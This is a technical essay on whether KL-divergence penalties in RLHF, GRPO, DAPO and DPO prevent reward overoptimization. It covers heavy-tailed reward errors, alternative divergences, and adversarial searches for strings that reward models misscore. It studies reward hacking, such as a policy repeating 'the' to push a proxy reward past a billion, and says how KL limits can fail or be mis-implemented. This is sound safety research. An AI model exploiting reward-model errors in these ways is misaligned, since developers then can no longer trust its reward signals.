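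The higher the coefficient, the more comparisons a developer needs to judge how good the policy is. For the policy that always says "yes", the coefficient on the medical question is 3.3. If raters compared pairs of the reference policy's answers to this question, 42% of the pairs would contain one "yes" and one "no". For the policy with the opening phrase, the coefficient is a billion. Raters would almost certainly never see the phrase, so the reward model could give it an absurd score even though people can tell that it is harmless.

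If KL divergence is a measure of evidence, it doesn't need to account for meaning. Defenders of the norm ball can't make the same argument, because the ball is supposed to contain only images with the same label. The similarity criticism still applies to anyone who cites a low KL divergence to show that a model behaves much as it did before.

The reply is also limited in practice, because real datasets contain few comparisons for any one question, and often none. The reward model therefore has to generalize from other questions, and we can't tell from the ratio between the two policies' probabilities whether it has done so correctly.

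### Averages inside the limit

The averaging criticism is more serious in RLHF than in image classification, because the KL budget limits only an average. In image classification, the norm limit applied to every image separately, so the criticism concerned only the score.

The KL divergence is partly an average over prompts, so it can be small even when behaviour changes a lot on a few of them. If the model reverses its answer to one question in a hundred and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.012 nats. A budget of 10 nats lets the policy diverge by 1,000 nats on 1% of prompts if it stays the same on the rest. Training tends to use the budget where each nat adds the most proxy reward, which may be where the reward model's errors are largest.

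A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume such a limit in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, but the usual training objective penalizes only the average across prompts.

Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens can also hide a change. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the medical question and then writes 499 tokens of justification, just as the reference policy would after a "yes". The total divergence is still 1.2 nats, but the average per token is 0.0024 nats.

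The biggest problem is that KL divergence is an average over outputs. As the bound on rare outcomes showed, making a very improbable output fairly common increases the divergence relatively little. The problem is worse if the reward model also gives some rare outputs enormous scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. They ask how often $X$ takes extreme values when the reference policy writes the outputs. A quantity is heavy-tailed if

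$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. A normal distribution, by contrast, is light-tailed.

Their first theorem states that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves any mean reward one cares to name, at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

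1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a desired gain $c$.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same, and scale down all other outputs to make room.
3. The mean reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of outputs now scores above $t$.
4. The divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

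The table applies this construction, with $c = 10$, to one heavy tail and one light one.

| Chance of a score above $x$ under the reference policy | Divergence if 1% of outputs score above 1,000 | Divergence if 0.001% of outputs score above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-x}$ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |

The mean reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case, whichever threshold the policy uses. In the heavy-tailed case, a rarer and more extreme exploit produces the same gain with 1/500 of the KL divergence.

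The derivation of the optimal policy also fails if the reward has a heavy tail, because the sum $Z(x)$ becomes infinite and the objective has no maximum, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a highest value and is not strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still treat a reward as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well and its highest values are large enough.

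If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its mean only slightly. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous while the true reward is no higher than the reference policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the proxy reward has stopped tracking progress but the model has become hardly any worse. The theorem applies equally to harm, though. If the damage done by the reference policy's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy at almost zero divergence can do any amount of damage on average.

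Kwa and colleagues expect that, for a fixed KL budget, the true reward will be close to the reference policy's. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use more of the budget, so the policy has to make them less frequent or stop using the budget to improve its ordinary answers. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy loses less of it by giving up quality than by exploiting less often. The argument is informal, and they present its conclusion as likely but unproved.

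### When KL works

The same work also contains a result that supports KL penalties. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. It multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ neither raises nor lowers the policy's true reward, so the policy improves as much as it would with a perfect reward. The result requires tails light enough for the optimal policy to exist at every $\beta$.

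A KL budget is also informative when rewards have light tails. If a reward, whether proxy or true, is normally distributed under the reference policy, its mean can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, which is about 4.5 at 10 nats.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions that sound reasonable do not suffice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes no error on very good or very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average, its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet if one keeps only outputs with very high proxy scores, nearly all of them come from this middle range and have lucky errors. However strict the selection, the expected true reward approaches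 only one standard deviation above the average, whereas with independent errors it would grow without bound. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but strict selection favours the best answers in the middle range.)

Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for methods that limit the probability ratio. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, essentially a quantilizer. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward eventually returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

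They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed errors, the true reward kept rising. With errors from two moderately heavy-tailed families, it rose and then fell, usually after 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the much more extreme Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly. Capping the ratio protects against rare outcomes, but it does not correct errors in the score.

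### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Current reward models do not seem to produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Both models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and the Starling model also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were close to normally distributed, and so were the Starling model's scores for Llama's texts. The Starling model's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The results for Llama's texts matter most, since nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

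Even 16,000 samples cannot reveal scores that occur once in a billion outputs, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with a gradient-guided method from research on jailbreaks. They then considered a policy that writes like Llama 99% of the time and produces the best string they had found the other 1%. The log probability of that string under Llama is −1339.70, so the divergence is

$$0.01 \times \big(\log 0.01 + 1339.70\big) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

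The paper gives the gain in mean reward as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571$, but this product is 0.0190. The printed answer is correct if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, so the paper probably has a sign error. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy that sampled only from the best-scoring 1/630,000 of Llama's outputs would have the same divergence and a far higher mean reward.

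This is reasonable evidence that these two reward models do not allow the easiest kind of exploit, though it does not cover every possible string or every reward model. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues observed that commonly used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt.

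To test the effect of heavy-tailed error in a reward model, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with proximal policy optimization on a proxy reward. The proxy was an ordinary reward model, which they treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its answers repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

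Training can overshoot a target of this kind, so the run shows that the usual training method can fail, but not necessarily that a strict budget would. The team points out that clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented the failure. Clipping does little harm when extreme scores are errors, but it discards useful information when they are real. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

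Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, but the true reward should have kept rising if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, with some features of bad answers raising the proxy score. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Under either explanation, KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds.

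### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

A policy can also stay close to the reference policy at every step and end up somewhere very different. For example, if the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability and the trained policy steps right 55% of the time, the divergence at each step is only 0.005 nats. After 10,000 steps, the reference policy is usually within a few hundred steps of where it started, but the trained policy is about 1,000 steps to the right.

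*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a practical example of this in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's typical glucose level moved far outside the healthy range.

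They therefore recommend comparing policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so comparing occupancy measures is the same as comparing answers. The two comparisons differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

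A developer who budgets the total KL divergence over a whole task avoids part of this problem. In the example of the two walkers, the total is 50 nats, which correctly indicates a large change that a limit on the average per step would miss. But a total budget that suits a task of 100 steps may be far too strict for one of 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

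$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - 1$$

They compared the two divergences in five settings: the diabetes simulation, traffic control, pandemic restrictions, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, a policy with no limit on divergence learned to block motorway entrances so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength.

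| Setting | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
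| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |

In the diabetes simulation, limits on actions produced no improvement, while a limit on occupancy produced most of the possible improvement. A KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well, at −48.9, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing states rather than from the choice of divergence. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this is weak evidence for changing the divergence. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

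### What chi-squared guarantees

The main theoretical result in *Correlated Proxies* starts from the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's own behaviour. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the changes in mean proxy and true reward after training, and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

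To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues measure both rewards in standard deviations and subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the remainder can account for at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy's rise. If the proxy rises by more than that, the true reward must have risen too.

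This guarantee does not require light tails, and no comparable one exists for limits on actions. But it is too weak to be useful at the KL divergences common in RLHF. Chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would then have to rise by at least 65 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. At 1 nat, the required rise can be as low as 0.57 standard deviations, which a real training run might meet.

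Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, say this method gives weak protection against the worst possible reward. They train the policy for the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case results in five environments. Their analysis also shows that a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour does not restrict the reward in situations that policy never reaches, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

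### Other replacements for KL

Huang and colleagues apply the chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy to convert probability ratios into rewards. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, so a large ratio converts to a much larger reward than in DPO.

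They prove that the amount of data needed to match a given policy then depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. With KL, it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, which leaves room for overoptimization. The proof assumes that each answer has a single underlying score that determines how often raters prefer it. They show that this kind of guarantee is impossible for preferences that no such score can describe.

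Zhang and colleagues study a wider family, the Rényi divergences:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. At order 2 it is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as the order goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. The next table gives the highest probability that a one-in-a-million outcome can reach under each.

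| Divergence | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% | 76% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.13% | 15% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.007% | 6% |
| Largest ratio | 0.0003% | 2% |

Part of this protection comes from allowing fewer policies, because a policy's Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never below its KL divergence. But a Rényi budget still improves on a KL budget. At order 2, a budget of about 0.69 nats keeps an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy to about one in a thousand, while a KL budget would have to be below 0.006 nats to do the same. The 0.69-nat budget is large enough for the policy to restrict itself to the better half of the reference policy's outputs.

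The higher orders also work for some heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier example, where the chance of a score above $x$ was $x^{-3}$, the rarer exploit had the smaller KL divergence. Its chi-squared divergence is 100 million, compared with 100,000 for the more common one, so a chi-squared budget would exclude both. This works only if the reward has a finite variance. If the chance is $x^{-1.5}$ instead, the variance is infinite, and the same construction has a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 at a threshold of a million and 0.0001 at a trillion. Chi-squared then fails in the same way as KL, although a strict cap on the ratio would still work.

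Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the rise in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The class excludes power laws such as $x^{-3}$, which produce extreme values even more often. The theorem also covers only the proxy reward, so it does not show that the true reward improves.

Their experiments do estimate true reward, using a stronger reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with their signs kept, to make them heavy-tailed. This preserves the ranking of answers, but at the eighth power a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

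A second experiment used a published attack that searches for token strings, often nonsensical, that a reward model scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the scores from a separate reward model eventually fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. This suggests that optimization can produce heavy tails in a reward model's scores even if they seemed light-tailed on ordinary text. The reward model scored only the answers, without the prompts, so this was not a normal RLHF run.

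Both experiments used the same penalty coefficient for every divergence. For any given policy, a Rényi penalty is at least as strict as a KL penalty with the same coefficient, so the results do not separate the effect of its shape from the effect of its strength. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

None of these replacements makes the limit better reflect changes in meaning. The harmless phrase and the reversed medical answer each change the probability of all the new policy's outputs by a single factor, so their Rényi divergences are 20.7 and 1.2 nats at every order. Chi-squared makes the mismatch far worse, with values of about a billion for the phrase and 2.3 for the reversal. These divergences are reasonable measures of how little evidence the developer has, but poor measures of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

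Learned measures could capture changes in meaning better, but they have the same weakness that perceptual distances had for images. Laidlaw and colleagues already need a neural network to estimate occupancy divergence, which they cannot calculate directly, and they retrain the network as the policy changes. A developer could likewise have a language model sort answers by what they advise, and limit how much the share of each kind changes. The opening phrase would then add nothing to the divergence, and the reversed answer would still add 1.2 nats. But training would also favour harmful answers that the sorting model misclassified as harmless.

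## Whether the KL budget limits the optimizer in practice

The realism criticism is weaker against a KL budget because the developer runs the optimizer, but only if training enforces the limit. Many runs use a KL penalty, which sets no limit, and some recent training recipes have no KL term at all. Even an enforced limit applies only during training. Afterward, someone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a user can run best-of-n outside the developer's budget by drawing 100 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

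### What the penalty does in GRPO

Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that became popular with reasoning models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, for example 16. It computes each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The usual objective also subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the divergence from a fixed reference policy, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) still uses this form.

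Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much divergence a reward can offset. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. A fixed $\beta$ is therefore a much weaker restraint on prompts that the model usually gets wrong.

The same division also limits the effect of extreme scores. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If the other 15 responses score zero, a mistaken score of a billion therefore has no more influence than a mistaken score of 10. This removes much of the danger in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues, where the proxy reward passed a billion. However, the faulty response still gets the largest advantage in its group every time it appears.

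A less obvious problem concerns the estimate of the divergence. *fg-expo* (2026) gives the standard formula for a single token $y$, leaving out the preceding text:

$$\hat{K}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this equals the KL divergence. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and that is a different matter. If the program holds the sampled tokens fixed and differentiates the formula, the average gradient for tokens drawn from the current policy is

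$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \hat{K}(y)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the reversed divergence, which is averaged over the reference policy's tokens instead of the trained policy's. The reversed divergence gives little protection against outcomes that are rare under the reference policy. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one half adds 6.2 nats to the usual divergence but only 0.69 nats to the reversed one. The increase in the reversed divergence would be almost the same if the token had started at one in a trillion.

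A developer could therefore log the correct KL divergence throughout a run while the penalty acted on something else. Older RLHF programs avoid this by subtracting the log ratio from the reward, so divergence lowers the reward for the text produced.

*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for research on catalysts, has a more serious version of the problem in its printed formula. The penalty is the plain log ratio, $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over a response's tokens and placed directly in the loss. The reference policy's log probability does not depend on the parameters being trained, so it disappears from the gradient. The remaining gradient averages to roughly zero and cannot pull the policy back towards the reference. The paper reports that the term does restrain drift in practice, so its code may differ from the formula, or something else may have kept the policy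 close.

### Targets and hard limits

A developer who wants a budget can adjust the penalty during training to target a chosen divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *fg-expo* also proposes replacing GRPO's fixed penalty coefficient with an adaptive one. A hard limit is stricter because the program measures the divergence at regular intervals, stops training when it reaches the limit, and restores the last saved model within the limit.

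Even a hard limit on KL depends on an estimate. A program can check exactly whether an image is inside a norm ball by comparing its pixel values with the original's. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the program has to estimate KL by sampling some responses and averaging their log ratios. The sample can miss rare responses with very large log ratios, even when they make up much of the true average.

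For example, the best string that Kwa and colleagues found in their search against the Starling reward model had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote this string in one response out of a thousand, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 1.3 nats. An estimate from 1,000 sampled responses would miss the string 37% of the time and be close to zero.

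It also matters whether the divergence is measured per token or per response. GRPO usually averages it over a response's tokens, while the sample code in Lambert's textbook sums the log probabilities over the whole response. GRPO divides both the reward and the penalty by length, so the averaging does not change the balance between them. But the logged average can mislead a developer who treats it as a budget. At 0.01 nats per token, a 24-token reply has a divergence of 0.24 nats, while a 20,000-token chain of reasoning has a divergence of 200 nats. Spread over those 20,000 tokens, the 10 nats that Ziegler and his co-authors allowed for cheerful text would come to 0.0005 nats per token.

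### Moving the reference policy

The reference policy can change during training. Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A developer who replaces it during training moves the centre of the KL ball, and the policy can then move the full KL budget away from the new reference.

The formula for the optimal policy gives the effect exactly. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the reward model stays the same, the policy after $k$ rounds is

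$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. Ten rounds with $\beta$ at 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as a single round with $\beta$ at 0.01.

A per-round KL budget also fails to limit total drift when each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. If the original policy insults the user once in a million replies and each round allows 1 nat, the policy can insult the user in up to 9.5% of replies after the first round, 68% after the second, and 100% after the third. The final policy is 13.8 nats from the original, although no round used more than 1 nat. A single budget of 3 nats would have allowed insults in about 26% of replies.

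At the extreme, the reference policy is the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some versions of GRPO work this way, and uses the same kind of penalty in experiments that train models from scratch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its errors increased during training. The penalty helped by keeping each update small, but it did not limit how far the policy could move in total.

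A reset is easier to defend if the developer also collects new human judgements. The reward model then learns from responses near the new centre, and the budget again keeps the policy close to responses that people have judged. If the reward model stays the same, a reset only weakens the limit.

### Recipes that drop the KL term

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a system for training reasoning models, with published code and data. Training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on mathematics problems with this system raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for an ordinary GRPO run.

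DAPO has no KL term. The paper's argument is that the restriction is unnecessary because a reasoning model's outputs can move far from those of the initial model during training. This is weak by itself, because a KL budget is meant to prevent large divergence. A better reason is that DAPO uses a program instead of a reward model. The program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or −1. If this check works equally well on all text, moving away from the initial model doesn't make the reward less reliable.

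The results do not show that removing the KL term helped. The paper adds its other changes one at a time and reports the score after each, but gives no separate result for removing it.

DAPO's reward could also be wrong. At first, the program penalized every response over the length limit, including those with sound reasoning. Leaving these responses out of the training signal raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. The researchers also rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, because a program can misread formulas. Checking the final answer also misses problems elsewhere in a response. Very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words, which are typical of overoptimization in RLHF. DAPO addressed this by giving every token equal weight in the loss, so that long responses counted for more, and by gradually penalizing excessive length.

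DAPO limits each update by clipping. Once a token is 1.28 times as probable as it was when the current batch was sampled, the objective stops rewarding further increases. But each new batch starts from the latest policy, and a 1.28-fold increase per batch compounds to a factor of a million after 56 batches. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopts DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits for prolonged training, to keep the outputs varied.

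Other papers give different reasons for dropping the KL term. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that dropping it encourages exploration, but warns that the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and math reasoning, dropped it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. This reason has nothing to do with whether the limit was useful. Other small teams may well face the same problem.

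### Recipes that keep it

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps a frozen reference policy and sets the KL coefficient to 0.1, with the stated aim of preventing overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* keeps its KL term to guard against damaged language, changes in format and "exploitative outputs". These are the reasons RLHF researchers have given since 2019. Most implementations of RLHF itself, as opposed to training on problems with checkable answers, still include the KL term.

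Training can degrade a model even with a KL penalty. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether models can explore a scene until they reach a given viewpoint. The starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time. After GRPO, the success rate was 15.0% with the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0.05 and 9.4% with $\beta$ at 0.01. The smaller drop under the stronger penalty is a point in favour of KL regularization, but training still removed about 40% of the model's original success rate.

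Policies may stay fairly close to the reference even without a KL penalty. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that among the many policies that do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. The study also found that forgetting of earlier tasks rose with divergence, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The tendency to stay close makes dropping the KL term, as some recipes do, less alarming, but it doesn't limit how far a policy can move. If the reward is faulty, the nearest policy with a high score may also exploit the fault.

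These examples don't show how the largest developers train their models. The DAPO team complained in 2025 that the published accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 concealed key training details. The public recipes do show that the realism criticism has a counterpart in RLHF. A developer can impose a KL budget, but anyone who relies on one as a safeguard needs to check that the training run used it and that the penalty did what its formula was meant to do.

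### Fresh labels or a KL penalty

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organization FAR AI, argues that many plans for making AI safe depend on helper models that the main model could exploit. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model. The post rates the main model's ability to exploit the reward model as medium and its incentive to do so as high, because training maximizes the reward model's score. It rates the overall risk as high, compared with low to medium for training that only imitates human examples. These ratings are the authors' judgements.

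A commenter objected that RLHF does not need a robust reward model if people keep rating the current policy's outputs. When the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the bad outputs appear in the next batch that people rate, and their ratings correct the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be right on average about what the policy writes now, not about every possible text, and each new set of labels makes a little more optimization safe.

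One of the post's authors partly agreed but thought the number of labels could be enormous. A modest number may be enough if the reward model generalizes well from each correction, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct most of its errors one by one. The main reason the author saw why RLHF might not need adversarial robustness was that the KL penalty might already be enough. The commenter replied that the penalty was presumably an important factor, but that ordinary RLHF also tolerates faults well and needs fewer labels as models improve.

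The two explanations are compatible. The budget limits how far the policy can move before the next labels arrive, and the new labels make it safe to update the reference policy. A developer who collects labels only once has to rely on the budget alone, while one who collects them constantly could allow more total divergence, provided that the policy doesn't find and exploit a new error faster than people can respond.

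The author also suggested a more cautious procedure. The developer trains a policy against the current reward model, has people judge the policy's outputs, and corrects the reward model. The developer then restores the policy's last checkpoint and repeats the training with the corrected reward model. The policy the developer keeps should therefore never have learned from an error that people later caught. The author expected this to require many more labels than ordinary RLHF.

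The commenter also wondered whether DPO would remove the problem, since it has no separate reward model. The author suspected that reward hacking would become implicit rather than disappear, and proposed a study like the one by Gao and colleagues.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

In one such study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. All three raise the probability of the responses people preferred, relative to the reference policy, and lower the probability of those they rejected. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

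All three methods overoptimized. As the KL divergence increased, the model's win rate first rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than the others at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost at once.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, also fitted these results well. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, had a similar error, so these results are not enough to choose between them. GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human raters.

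DPO's $\beta$ controls divergence only indirectly. In these experiments, it clearly affected the KL divergence at the end of training, but the loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B the same probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes DPO's loss, including one that nearly always answers C.

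Suppose the reference policy answers C 0.1% of the time. A policy that answers C 99.9% of the time would have a divergence of 6.9 nats and exactly the same loss as the reference policy. In ordinary RLHF, the KL term would include that divergence, because training samples from the policy. DPO never samples from the policy, so it cannot measure the divergence. The team also trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

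The choice of loss affects how far the policy moves. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when that gap is $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching that gap means that the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 22,000. IPO generally ended at lower divergences than DPO for the same $\beta$ and overoptimized less. Two developers who report the same $\beta$ but use different losses may therefore have set very different limits.

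Rafailov and colleagues also tried a correction that discourages long responses, because DPO is known to exploit raters' preference for length. The correction changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop the overoptimization. This is a small example of the coverage criticism, since the correction addressed one known error but left others that training could exploit.

### Searching for the reward model's errors

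If a reward model survives an ordinary RLHF run, it may be robust, or the run may not have searched hard enough. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tests this with its deliberate attack, called Adv-RM. The attacking policy earns more when the target reward model gives its response a high score and a second reward model gives it a low one:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

$R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The policy earns this reward only if the target scores the response above the average for the starting model's responses to that prompt. Without that condition, none of the attacks met the researchers' strict standard for success.

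For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary RLHF for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the policy's response higher than another response but a judge preferred the other response. The table gives the success rates against three leading reward models. People judged 50 pairs of responses for each method.

| Target reward model | Ordinary RLHF, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
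|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
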